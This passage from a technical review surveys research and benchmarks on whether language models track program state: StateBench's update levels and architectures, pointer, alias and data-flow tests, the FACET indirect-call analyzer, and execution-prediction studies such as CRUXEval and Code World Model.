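| Transformer whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input length | nothing beyond self-referential updates, if TC0 ≠ NC1; the exact set is unknown |
| Idealized version of the same, which attends only to the best-matching positions | everything up to self-referential updates and nothing beyond, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
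| Gated DeltaNet with non-negative eigenvalues | all overwrite problems and some self-referential ones |
| Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues allowed | all four levels |

The difference between the last two rows comes from the formula that updates the network's memory, a matrix S:

```
S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ
```

For each token, the network computes a key k (a vector of length 1), a value v, a gate α between 0 and 1, and a write strength β. With α = 1 and β = 1, the update overwrites whatever the memory held in the direction of k with v. With β = 2, v = 0 and k = (1, −1)/√2, the matrix in parentheses swaps two rows of the memory. If β can't exceed 1, the same key can at most replace both rows with their average, which loses the information about which was which. The matrix has an eigenvalue of 1 − β, so allowing β to exceed 1 means allowing negative eigenvalues.

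The new paper constructs a network with non-negative eigenvalues that can tell whether a count is odd or even. The network's numbers are chosen so that rounding moves them back and forth between two states. An earlier theorem implied that no such network could do this, but that theorem holds for exact arithmetic, whereas the construction relies on rounding.

### How models score on StateBench

The benchmark, StateBench, consists of generated problems with 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables and between 8 and 64,000 assignments, though the median is only 49. Each begins as a swap problem that also contains between 1 and 64 plain assignments. A script produces the easier versions by replacing every swap with an addition that gives the same result, or with the constant that the swap would have copied. For the write-once version, it replaces every assignment with the variable's initial value. All four versions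 therefore have the same variables and assignments in the same positions, so differences in score should reflect the type of update. Each problem has one correct final state and four incorrect ones, so random guessing would score 20% on average in the multiple-choice setting.

Every problem also exists in six text formats. One looks like program code, and four others describe spreadsheet cells, painted cubes, people moving between rooms, and colored status lights. The sixth is modeled on RULER, an earlier test of long-context models, and hides "magic numbers" in an essay.

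Some of the problems are labelled as harder than they are. Permutations of four or fewer objects form solvable groups, which is why the classic test uses five. By the paper's algebra, swap problems with two or four variables therefore belong to the self-referential level.

In one set of experiments, the researchers trained models with 275 million parameters from scratch on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments, then tested them on sequences of up to 64,000. The transformers learned the write-once and overwrite problems at the trained lengths but did not fully learn the swaps. Beyond those lengths, transformers without position information got worse immediately, while those with a common position encoding maintained their performance up to roughly ten times the training length. Gated DeltaNet models solved the three easier levels perfectly at every length. They also learned the swaps at the trained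 lengths, and the version with negative eigenvalues maintained its performance on them up to about ten times the training length. Hybrids of the two architectures did about as well as the DeltaNet version they contained.

The StateBench paper reports the best score across the six formats for each model trained on ordinary text and code. Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters, and a hybrid of the same size both did well on write-once problems and reached about 90% on overwrites. On swaps, they scored no better than chance at any length. The hybrid's architecture can in theory express every level, so its failure on swaps must come from what it learned. These models also did much better on the magic-number format than on the same sequence of updates written as spreadsheet instructions.

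The researchers also tested four proprietary models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. These had to write the final state instead of choosing from five options. All four did well on write-once and overwrite problems. On self-referential updates and swaps, their accuracy declined as the input grew, reaching chance at between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

The circuit bounds don't explain this pattern well. In theory, the important distinction for transformers is between self-referential updates and swaps, but the frontier models broke down on both. Models that reason in writing also aren't subject to the one-pass limit. A simpler explanation is that an overwrite makes everything before it irrelevant, while an addition or a swap preserves the effect of earlier steps, including any mistakes. StateBench scores only the final state, so its scores don't show whether a model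 wrote too few steps or wrote them all and made a mistake partway through.

### Does ordinary code need the harder levels?

To connect the benchmark with real programs, the paper measures sensitivity, the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final output. Median sensitivity is 0.08 for write-once and overwrite problems, 0.76 for self-referential problems and 0.75 for swaps. Models trained on swap problems were less accurate on those with higher sensitivity.

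The researchers made the same measurement on CRUXEval, a set of short Python functions with known inputs and outputs. Many of the functions have very low sensitivity, many have very high sensitivity, and the rest are spread between. The researchers conclude that the harder levels matter for natural code.

That conclusion is plausible, but the measurement supports it only weakly. The theorem linking sensitivity to the levels concerns how sensitivity grows as sequences get longer, and a short program can be highly sensitive just because every step affects its output. For example, a function that strips the spaces from a string, converts it to lower case and adds an exclamation mark is highly sensitive for this reason, but following it requires no counting or swapping. CRUXEval functions are also far shorter than the sequences on which the frontier models failed, so their sensitivity alone is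 weak evidence of how accurately those models predict what the functions return.

### Swapping values is not aliasing

The paper calls its hardest level "assignment by reference", which sounds like the indirection that compilers have to deal with. But the benchmark carries out each swap by copying values through a temporary variable:

```
TMP <- a;
a <- c;
c <- TMP;
```

Afterwards `c` and `TMP` hold equal numbers in separate cells. If the next line sets `c` to 11, `TMP` doesn't change. No two names in StateBench share a cell, and every assignment names the one cell it changes, so every update is what compiler writers call a strong update. A model could therefore score 100% at every level and still misread the shared list of hosts, where appending to `a["hosts"]` also changes `b["hosts"]`.

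A version with shared cells would need statements that rebind names as well as statements that mutate cells. Single-element lists in Python are enough to show the idea:

```python
x = [1]     # line 1
y = [2]     # line 2
p = x       # line 3
p[0] = 5    # line 4
p = y       # line 5
p[0] = 7    # line 6
```

At the end, `x` is `[5]` and `y` is `[7]`. Finding the last assignment to each name, which solves ordinary overwrite problems, gives 1 and 2. To answer correctly, a model has to work out where `p` pointed at each write. A matched control could write `x[0] = 5` and `y[0] = 7` directly and use lines 3 and 5 for an unrelated variable. Since both programs would have the same length and final values, any gap in accuracy between them would measure how much harder the alias makes the problem.

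In the theory, this example stays at the overwrite level. One overwritten cell records where `p` points and so determines which of the other cells each write changes. Such a cascade of overwritten cells is still aperiodic. With a fixed number of names and cells, any pattern of sharing has finitely many states and so fits within the four levels. A benchmark with shared cells could therefore separate the difficulty of the composition from the number of references a model must follow to find the cell that changes, which StateBench can't do.

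Real programs also create new objects as they run, so the number of cells has no fixed limit. StateBench covers only finitely many variables and leaves an unbounded number to future work. The unbounded case would matter especially for recurrent networks, because a memory of fixed size and precision can't hold the contents of an ever-growing number of cells.

### Learning to track state from printed values

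The results so far leave open how a model would learn to track state from the kind of text it normally trains on. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues studied this in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) by turning the S5 problem into transcripts of interactive Python sessions. The commands shuffle five variables, and occasional `print` statements show some of their values. A model learns by predicting the next token, so it has to know the state to predict what Python will print. The printouts are partial because showing the whole state would let a model ignore everything before it.

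The researchers first fine-tuned a small transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, on sessions of 64 commands. Its accuracy on simple swaps fell quickly as printouts became less frequent, from every command to every fourth. It never learned to handle commands that rearranged all five variables at once.

They then trained three models of about 280 million parameters from scratch on these harder commands, starting with 8 commands and a printout after each, and working up to 64 commands with a printout after every eighth. In all five training runs, DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues, a close relative of the Gated DeltaNet in StateBench, learned to track the state and kept doing so on sessions of 128 commands with printouts 16 commands apart. The transformer and the DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues did not learn to do this. In the successful network, they found one component that consistently set β to about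 2, the value that makes a swap possible.

These sessions show every change, which real code often doesn't. Siems and colleagues describe three ways in which a reader of code can lose sight of a change:

- The program branches on something the reader can't see, such as a random number or a reply from an outside service.
- The reader skips a long loop or a recursive call and estimates its effect.
- The reader has to work backwards from an output to an input, and several inputs fit.

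When a program's state is uncertain, the best a model can do is keep a probability for each possible state. Suppose a program swaps `a` and `b` if a random number is below 0.5. Afterwards, each order has a probability of one half. If the program then prints `a` and the output is its old value, the original order becomes certain. A compiler's weak update also keeps both possibilities, but assigns them no probabilities.

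Linear recurrent networks such as DeltaNet have trouble tracking these probabilities. After ruling out some states, a model has to rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add to 1, and a linear update can't do that. In one of the paper's examples, each round of an uncertain swap and a partial printout halves a number that the network needs, so after 20 rounds it is less than a millionth of its original size, and eventually it is lost to rounding. The paper demonstrates this for two natural ways of storing the probabilities, which is strong evidence of a problem but doesn't rule out that another way would work. Its experiments also used only synthetic sessions, without the control flow or memory management of real programs.

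### What changes when a model can run code

A coding agent can write 64,000 swaps to a file and have Python execute them in a fraction of a second, with no loss of accuracy as the sequence grows. The limits on one forward pass and the errors in long written reasoning then no longer affect that run. A printed value serves the same purpose as a written reasoning step, and the interpreter computes it correctly.

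The theory is therefore most relevant when an agent works without running anything, such as when it reads a function to decide whether a change is safe or works with code that needs a database it can't reach. The StateBench results give little reason for concern over a few lines of plain assignments. The risk is greater when many changes build on one another with no observation in between. An agent can reduce that risk by checking the state more often, though the output fills its context window.

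## Tests that question models about pointers, aliases and data flow

StateBench names every cell that changes, so it can't show whether a model follows references. Other researchers have come closer to testing this by asking models the questions that a static analyzer answers, such as whether two pointers refer to the same cell or which functions a call can reach. The meaning of a score depends on where the correct answers came from. A recorded run gives exact answers for that run only, while a sound analyzer covers every run but may include pointer or call targets that don't occur in any run.

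### Whether two pointers share an address

*CodeSense* (2025) is a benchmark built from the code of 744 real projects in C, Python and Java. Only 49 of its more than 4,000 questions concern aliasing, all of them in C. They ask whether two pointers hold the same address at some point in a function. The correct answers come from recorded runs, in which a debugger captured variable values and memory addresses. Roy, Chen and colleagues (2026), who developed the benchmark, illustrate the task with a function that contains these lines:

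```c
int x = 100;
p = &x;
q = p;
x = 200;
```

At the end, `p` and `q` are aliases. The last line changes the value in `x` but not the address that either pointer holds.

*CodeSense* evaluated 14 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the results don't describe current models. The paper reports high performance on the pointer questions, although the same models correctly predicted the result of a single C statement less than 30% of the time. It also found that models answered well when an assignment such as `p = q` was visible in the code.

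Guessing can't explain high scores across many models, but it limits what 49 questions can show. If half the correct answers were "yes", a model that flipped a coin would have about a 4% chance of getting 31 or more right. With 14 such models, the chance that at least one would do so is nearly half. A score of 44 out of 49 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 78% and 96%, so small differences between models on this test mean little.

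Surface cues are a bigger problem. Suppose a model follows no pointers at all and answers "yes" whenever it sees one pointer assigned to the other:

| Lines before the question | Do `p` and `q` share an address? | Answer based on the cue |
|---|---|---|
| `p = &x; q = p;` | yes | yes |
| `p = &x; q = &y;` | no | no |
| `p = &x; q = p; p = &y;` | no | yes (wrong) |
| `p = &x; q = &y; r = &q; *r = p;` | yes | no (wrong) |

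This model would score 100% on a test made up of only the first two kinds of program. It would get the third program wrong because a later assignment makes the pointers point to different places, and the fourth because the program changes `q` without naming it. A convincing test would need many programs like the last two, each paired with a near-identical one that has the opposite answer.

Even a model that actually follows the pointers has shown this only for the recorded run, but an agent about to change a function also needs to know what happens on other inputs.

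### Listing everything a pointer may refer to

A whole points-to set is much harder to guess than a yes-or-no answer. In *Exploring Code Analysis*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2023) asked models to list the variables that a pointer might refer to during execution. The current version covers 21 models, up to the GPT-5 family of 2025. Its pointer test has 342 cases from 40 C programs, which average only 68 lines. The correct answers come from Frama-C, a sound analyzer, and the models worked from the code alone, without examples.

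The score is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of variables that appear in both sets by the number that appear in either:

```
J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|
```

If a program points `p` at `a` or `b` depending on a condition, the correct set of targets is {a, b}. A model that answers {a} scores 1/2, and one that answers {a, b, c} scores 2/3. The study averages these scores within each program and then across programs.

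GPT-5-mini had the best result, 0.552, followed by GPT-5 with 0.516. Many other models of the period scored around 0.3, and the older CodeLlama-13b scored 0.136. Most individual answers were either entirely right or entirely wrong. This may be partly because a model that names one variable can only score 1 or 0 when a pointer has one possible target. But the averages also varied widely between programs, so a user could not have predicted from a model's overall score whether it would handle a particular program.

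The comparison with Frama-C may be somewhat unfair to the models. When the reference set includes a target that the pointer never has, a model loses points for correctly leaving it out. It is unclear how often this happened, but it seems unlikely to explain most of such a large gap in programs this short.

Ma and colleagues found that models parsed syntax better than they analyzed data, and suggested that this reflects fundamental rather than temporary limitations. Their pointer scores only weakly support that, because the best model scored four times as high as CodeLlama-13b, which looks more like progress than a fixed limit. GPT-5-mini also beat the larger GPT-5, so the scores don't rise consistently with general ability, and extrapolating from them to the models of late 2026 would be risky.

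These two tests are the most direct tests of how models handle pointers. Together they contain 391 cases, and newer models have superseded every model they covered. The results show that aliasing was a real difficulty for 2025 models, at least when a task required complete answers, but not how large the difficulty is now.

### Shared and copied lists in Python

References in Python are implicit, so a reader can mistake a second name for a second object. *Assessing Code Understanding in LLMs* (Laneve, Spanò and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this confusion in a broader study, which showed seven chatbots altered versions of 11 small Python programs and asked whether each version was equivalent to the original. Some alterations added redundant copies of variables, which compilers remove by copy propagation. Others replaced constants with longer expressions, and a third group did both.

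Two functions show why added copies are awkward when the data are lists:

```python
def direct(a):
    a.append(1)
    return a

def through_b(a):
    b = a
    b.append(1)
    return a
```

The functions are equivalent, because `b = a` only gives the list another name. With `b = a[:]`, which copies the list, the second function would return `a` without the new element. A model that treats `b = a` as a copy will wrongly answer that the functions differ.

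Laneve and colleagues ran their tests in January and February 2025, on chatbots that used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The chatbots correctly judged 76% of the versions with altered constants, 69% of those with added copies, and 49% of those with both. The researchers observed more confusion with lists and arrays, and attributed it to a poor grasp of Python's assignment operator. Only Claude and DeepSeek, when used through their own websites, showed some ability to distinguish references from true copies.

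This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the chatbots' answers and did not measure it separately. The programs differed in many ways besides their use of lists. The Sieve of Eratosthenes, which removes items from a list, produced some of the worst results, and the researchers partly blame the remainder operation in its condition. They also make a small error in saying that Python assignment copies numbers, when it shares them just as it shares lists.

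The chatbots also leaned towards calling versions different. When a prompt mixed equivalent and broken versions without further context, they recognized 93% of the broken ones but only 54% of the equivalent ones. Because of this bias, the 93% probably overstates how well they understood the bugs. In an agent, the same bias would cause needless warnings more often than missed errors.

### Producing call graphs and data-flow paths

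In *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?*, Su and McMillan (2025) gave models the more demanding task of writing out a call graph, which records which functions call which, or the path that data take through a method. The correct answers came from two conventional tools, Doxygen for call graphs and Joern for data flow, and each test set contained thousands of methods. The researchers mainly tested GPT-4o mini and a Gemini model, both since superseded. For comparison, they also fine-tuned CodeLlama, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on outputs of the same tools.

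| Task | Gemini, no example | Gemini, one example | CodeLlama, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call graph, Java | 0.186 | 0.191 | 0.910 |
| Call graph, C/C++ | 0.180 | 0.265 | 0.310 |
| Data flow, Java | 0.0045 | 0.0522 | 0.54 |
| Data flow, C/C++ | 0.0022 | 0.0093 | 0.12 |

The scores are Jaccard indices. GPT-4o mini did about as badly as Gemini or slightly worse. Adding the instruction "Let's think step by step" to the prompts that included an example lowered seven of the eight scores for the two models.

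Much of this failure may have come from the output format. A single example raised Gemini's Java data-flow score more than tenfold, and one example is more likely to teach a model the output format than how to trace data. Fine-tuning on the tools' output raised the weaker CodeLlama's score on Java call graphs to 0.910. The Java prompts also contained only the calling methods, although Doxygen had built its graphs from entire projects. Su and McMillan note that they used simple prompts and no reasoning models or agents. The C/C++ scores remained low even after fine-tuning, so format probably isn't the whole explanation.

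Models looked much better when Ma and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question about data flow: whether one variable's value depends on another's. They again took the correct answers for Java from Joern, and used the tool Slither for Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached an F1 score of 0.898, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of real dependencies that the model finds).

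Guessing also distorts these scores. The researchers balanced the sample within each project, and always answering "yes" on a sample that is half "yes" and half "no" gives an F1 score of 0.667. GPT-5's score was barely higher, at 0.700. On a related task, in which models judged whether outside input could influence a variable, only five of the 21 models scored above 0.667.

The mistakes fit the idea that the models used surface cues. The models missed dependency chains that had several steps or crossed functions, and sometimes inferred that one variable depended on another because the two appeared together. On Java libraries, they handled simple patterns fairly steadily but did worse when the code involved aliasing or collections.

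*CoRe*, a 2025 benchmark by Danning Xie and colleagues, also tests models on static analysis tasks. Su and McMillan cite it as evidence that models more advanced than theirs still struggle when a task requires deeper semantic understanding. It covers several programming languages but, according to the comparison by Roy and colleagues, doesn't draw on real-world projects.

A model that scores poorly on static analysis questions may still program well. Su and McMillan found that fine-tuning open models on static analysis did not make them better at writing, summarizing or translating code, and that fine-tuning on those programming tasks did not improve their static analysis. The models were small, but the result is a reason not to use a points-to score to predict how often an agent will break a program. Predicting that requires tests in which the agent changes code.

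### Indirect calls, where a model assists an analyzer

People who build analysis tools with language models tend to be more optimistic. The RepoAudit paper, which describes an agent that searches code repositories for bugs, claims that models can infer what pointers refer to inside a single function. This is consistent with the CodeSense result, because the relevant assignments in a single function are often easy to see. It is harder to reconcile with scores of about 0.5 on C programs that average 68 lines, although those programs could pass pointers between functions and the test required complete sets.

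Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a model a more limited role in *Neuro-Symbolic Indirect-Call Analysis under Opaque Pointers*. Their system, FACET, tries to determine which functions a call through a function pointer can reach, which is a points-to question whose answers are functions. It applies fixed rules first, then consults a model about the cases the rules leave open.

One of their examples comes from the web server nginx. Each nginx module supplies a table of callbacks, and three fields of that table accept functions with the same parameter and return types. The modules store 25 functions in one of these fields, `create_loc_conf`, and 16 in the other two. In recorded runs, a call that uses `create_loc_conf` reached all 25 functions in that field and none of the other 16.

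An Andersen-style analysis found no targets for this call because it could not follow pointers through the array that holds the modules. Matching by type found all 41 functions. SEA, an earlier tool that uses a language model to judge whether each caller and function belong together, returned the 25 correct functions and 17 others. Whether a function is a correct target depends on its position in its module's table, and its name is a poor guide. Eight of the correct names end in `_create_conf`, but so do five of the six functions in one of the other fields.

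FACET uses debugging information to identify the field that a call reads, then collects the functions that the program stores in that field. In this example, its rules find the 25 functions without using a model. When the rules find no target for a call, or can't separate several candidates with matching types, FACET asks Gemini 3.7 Flash for a yes or no on each candidate.

The researchers tested the system on 14 C programs. They recorded which functions the programs called at 2,078 places while running test suites or realistic workloads.

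| Method | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 | Calls with no target found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial pointer analysis | 0.347 | 0.772 | 0.399 | 518 |
| FACET, rules only | 0.570 | 0.945 | 0.642 | 124 |
| FACET with Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.631 | 0.984 | 0.708 | 24 |
| SEA with the same Gemini model | 0.261 | 0.508 | 0.312 | not reported |

Macro F1 is the average across the programs. The precision figures are too low, because a function can be a real target even if no recorded run called it. Two of the researchers read the code for 6,828 cases in which no recorded run had called the function, with a third settling disagreements, and judged that the call was possible in 37% of them.

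SEA's score does not fairly measure what a model can do alone, because SEA's parser discarded more than half of the calls before the model saw them. On the remaining calls, SEA scored 0.509. FACET's rules scored higher, at 0.642, but that score covers all the calls, so the two are not directly comparable.

The model accounts for about a fifth of FACET's improvement over the initial analysis. It was most useful for calls where the rules had found no target, resolving 100 of 124. Changing the model made little difference, as three models from two companies scored between 0.689 and 0.714.

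The model may have produced this gain without following any pointers. FACET consults the model because a function's name and body can reveal its role, which is often enough to pick a plausible target. To check whether the model was relying on memorized code, the researchers replaced every field name in its prompts with a meaningless token. The score on the calls the model had resolved fell only from 0.792 to 0.790, but the functions' names could still have helped.

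FACET also ignores the model's suggestion to remove a target if the rules have already narrowed the call to one or two. Among the calls with recorded targets, this blocked 23 removals, 20 of which would have discarded a function that the program actually called. A coding agent that decides only by reading the code that a function is unreachable has no such safeguard, and may delete or change the function.

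## Tests that ask models to predict values during execution

Tests of execution prediction concern a single run, unlike static analysis questions, so running the program gives the right answer. CRUXEval, which Alex Gu and colleagues published in 2024, established the format for these tests. It consists of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, written by the language model Code Llama. In one task, the model being tested completes an assertion by filling in a function's output, and in the other it finds an input that produces a given output. Models now do very well on the first task. Meta's FAIR CodeGen team reports in *CWM* (2025) that a model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3%. Because the functions are so short, this score is little evidence of how well a model predicts longer runs.

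### From five iterations to 1,002

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026) introduces a benchmark with much longer runs. Its 400 cases come from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to hard programming-contest problems. The models could not use tools or run code.

Each case has four questions. Two ask for the final output of the same source code, one with an input that gives a short run and the other with an input that gives a longer run. The remaining two use the second input and ask for the values of several variables at a checkpoint, either partway through a loop or just after it ends.

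One of the programs takes a string of zeros and ones. It reduces every substring to a single digit by applying NAND from left to right (NAND gives 0 only if both inputs are 1), and counts the substrings that reduce to 1. Shortened and with its variables renamed, the core is:

```python
zeros, ones, total = 0, 0, 0
for ch in S:
    if ch == "0":
        zeros, ones = 1, zeros + ones
    else:
        zeros, ones = ones, zeros + 1
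    total += ones
print(total)
```

Here `zeros` and `ones` count the substrings ending at the current character that reduce to 0 and to 1. The short input, `00110`, takes five iterations:

| Character read | `zeros` | `ones` | `total` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The long input is `01` repeated 501 times. The program takes 1,002 iterations to process it and prints 251,502. At the checkpoint inside the loop, after 501 iterations, `total` is 63,250 and `ones` is 500.

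A model can answer without working through all 1,002 steps, because the total after k repetitions of `01` is k(k + 1), and 501 × 502 is 251,502. The checkpoint inside the loop falls in the middle of a repetition, so the total there is 250 × 251, plus 500 for the extra zero, or 63,250. A model that simulated every step correctly but stopped one character too late would answer 63,252 and 2, and both values would be wrong.

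The researchers tested seven settings of four models. The table gives the percentage of completed answers that were correct:

| Model and reasoning setting | Output, short run | Output, long run | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
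| Qwen3.8 27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For the three models tested with and without reasoning, reasoning raised the overall score by 33.1 to 55.2 percentage points, which fits the theory about written steps. Without reasoning, two of the models recovered almost no checkpoint states.

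The cleanest comparison between short and long runs uses pairs with identical source code. In 528 of 2,397 such pairs in Python, the answer was right for the short run but wrong for the long one, and the reverse was true in 147. With high reasoning, the counts were 339 and 26.

Models failed almost completely on 30 cases from NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs. All 30 use its network simplex routine, which finds a minimum-cost flow through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of 120 questions correctly, but none of those 6 were about state. The other six settings got no questions right. Grading required an exact match, but ignoring stray spaces at the ends of answers would have added only five correct answers.

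A single routine can't represent library code in general. In *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications*, Li, Su and Lyu (2026) altered a library's own unit tests and asked agents to predict the values those tests check. On NetworkX, an agent using the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 80% right.

### Why longer runs are harder

The obvious explanation for the drop is that a longer run gives the model more state to keep track of. The checkpoint researchers tested this by defining state load, which adds up the size of the program's reachable data, |S|, over all T steps of a run:

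```
L = |S_1| + |S_2| + ... + |S_T|
```

The researchers found no evidence that state load adds to error after adjusting for the kind of question, the model and the source collection, using 8,721 predictions on 313 programs. With run length and peak state size held constant, doubling the load multiplied the odds of a mistake by 0.86 (95% interval 0.73 to 1.01). When they pooled all four kinds of question, a higher load went with more errors in 14 of the 15 possible Python comparisons, but the kinds of question also differ in difficulty, which can produce such a pattern by itself.

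This doesn't prove that state load is harmless, because load, run length and peak size rise and fall together so closely that a statistical model can hardly separate their effects. But when the researchers left load out, neither of the other two measures had a clear effect either.

The drop from 93.0% to 77.0% is therefore real, but state tracking may not be the only cause. A longer input can also make the program take different branches, produce larger numbers and require a longer answer. The checkpoint questions add code that stops the program, and the model has to get every requested variable right. In the NAND example, the state after the loop includes the final output and two other values, so the model has more chances to make a mistake.

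A small pilot in the same paper suggests that finding a shortcut is only part of the difficulty. For 12 hard programs, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol a correct rule that could replace some of the repeated computation. Correct answers rose from 24 to 26 out of 36, and did not rise when the model also had to show its reasoning. Some answers stated the rule correctly but then made errors in arithmetic, copying or state tracking.

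Li and colleagues looked for causes of error by testing agents that could search and read a repository but not run it. The agents answered 2,492 questions about seven Python libraries. For each question, the researchers measured how much code affected the answer, how many update steps led to it, and how many separate inputs combined to produce it. Accuracy tended to be lower when any of these measures was higher. After adjustment for the other measures, only the number of inputs was still associated with lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.127, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. In one failure, the agent built a graph correctly and listed the paths through it, but ignored an argument that limited paths to two edges.

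### Training a model on execution traces

If poor execution prediction limits agents, training a model to predict execution should make it a better agent. Meta's Code World Model, described in *CWM*, is the most direct test of this idea. Its training data include traces of more than 120 million Python functions. A trace alternates between the values of the local variables and the next line that Python executes, so the model learns what each line does to the state.

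In an experiment with a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model, adding Python traces raised its CRUXEval output score from 44.6% to 73.9%. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues for an agent to fix, went from 18.6% to 18.4%. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* cites this contrast as a reason to measure execution prediction separately from agent performance.

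The result is evidence against using CRUXEval scores to predict how good an agent will be, but weaker evidence that execution prediction doesn't matter. The two SWE-bench scores differ by about one issue in 500, and chance could hide a real gain of a few points. A model that fixes fewer than one issue in five may also fail mostly for other reasons, such as looking in the wrong file. SWE-bench accepts any fix that passes its tests, so making fewer silent errors would not raise a model's score.

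Agents can also run code, which makes some predictions unnecessary. But Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* that an agent still has to choose what to run. SWE-bench scores don't show how well an agent makes that choice.

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examined where the full-sized Code World Model goes wrong when it writes out a trace. The model answered 85.0% of CRUXEval's output questions correctly in this format. Strings made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong answers. Some other failures were traces that ran past the length limit because the model had to write out the state after every line.

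Rahmani then nested simple functions inside one another. With five nested functions that worked on numbers, lists, sets or dictionaries, the model made no mistakes in 10 samples of each type. With five nested string functions, it was right only 25% of the time. It had averaged 95.3% on those string functions individually, so it would have scored about 79% if the errors were independent. Rahmani attributes the problem to models reading text as tokens. The characters `-.` form one token on their own, but that token doesn't appear when the model reads `a-.-.b`, so the model can fail to find the separator.

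Rahmani found a different weakness on long sequences. In programs that repeatedly rearrange the values of five variables, as in the S5 problem, accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. The model usually applied each command correctly, but it eventually wrote down a command that was not in the program, which made every later state wrong. When Rahmani supplied the true command at each step, the model still had 90% accuracy after 128 steps, or about one mistake in 1,200 steps if errors were independent.

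Rahmani concludes that the model's main problem is inventing commands rather than updating state. This is convincing for a straight list of assignments, where the next command is always the next line. In a program with branches, the next line depends on the current values, so the ability to follow the right command is harder to separate from the ability to update state.

### Simulation or familiar patterns

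A model can predict an output correctly because the code resembles something in its training data. One way to check for this is to change the rules of the language. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave 11 models programs in a small C-like language, along with formal rules for what each symbol means. In one version, familiar operators trade meanings, so that `+` subtracts and `-` adds. In another, symbols from the rarely seen Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators. The table shows the percentage of final states that four of the models predicted correctly for short, human-written programs:

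| Model | Ordinary rules | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |

Swapping familiar operators lowered accuracy more than introducing unknown ones, which shows how strongly some models associate `+` with addition. These models may still have been simulating execution, because a model that carefully followed every step under the ordinary rules of C would also score close to zero on the swapped version. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result is more informative, because remembered answers to ordinary programs would not have helped it. Its accuracy was lower on machine-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, where it scored 69% under the ordinary rules and 39% under the swapped ones.

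Another approach keeps the rules but rewrites the program without changing what it does. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, made five kinds of change to programs, such as renaming variables and moving the last steps of a loop outside it. They report that scores fell by as much as 70 points and conclude that models lack a stable understanding of what code does.

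The largest drops probably make the problem look worse than it is. They came from moving steps out of loops, and all nine models, from the small Llama 3.2 to Gemini 3, kept between 24% and 33% of their original score on the contest programs. The losses would be this uniform if the change was possible in only about 30% of the programs and the rest counted as failures. Renaming is a fairer test, because almost every program has variables to rename. After renaming, GPT-5.2 scored 98.5%, slightly above its original 97.1%, while Gemini 3 fell from 100% to 68.1%.

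Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also had experts read the models' explanations of their correct answers. The experts found flawed reasoning behind 55% of Llama 3.2's correct answers, but only 0.2% of those from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The newer models may have seen the contest problems in training, but memorizing an answer would not by itself produce a correct explanation of how the program reaches it.

*CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark from the similarly named *CoRe* (2025), combines rewrites with questions about values in the middle of a run. It has 255 solutions to 60 problems, and a model passes a problem only if it predicts the output of every solution on every test. With step-by-step prompting, Claude 4.5 averaged 88.5% across solutions but passed only 68.1% of problems. This gap doesn't show that the rewrites confused the model, although Gao and colleagues regard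 such gaps as a lack of robustness. There are about four solutions per problem, so a model with the same average accuracy whose mistakes were independent would pass only about 60% of problems.

They also describe "superficial execution", in which a model predicts the output correctly but gets intermediate values wrong. When asked for direct answers, GPT-5 passed the output test on 85% of problems but correctly answered only 19% of the questions about intermediate values. Step-by-step prompting raised the 19% to 65%. DeepSeek V3.2 was worse at predicting outputs but correctly answered 68% of the intermediate-value questions when asked for direct answers. GPT-5's low score may therefore be due more to how it responds to the direct-answer prompt than to how it follows code.

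Altering published tests gives better evidence of recall. An agent using DeepSeek V3.1 correctly answered 73% of the questions that Li and colleagues took from unmodified library tests, and 61% after they changed the inputs and regenerated the answers. The altered tests might have been somewhat harder, but recall of the originals probably explains part of the drop.

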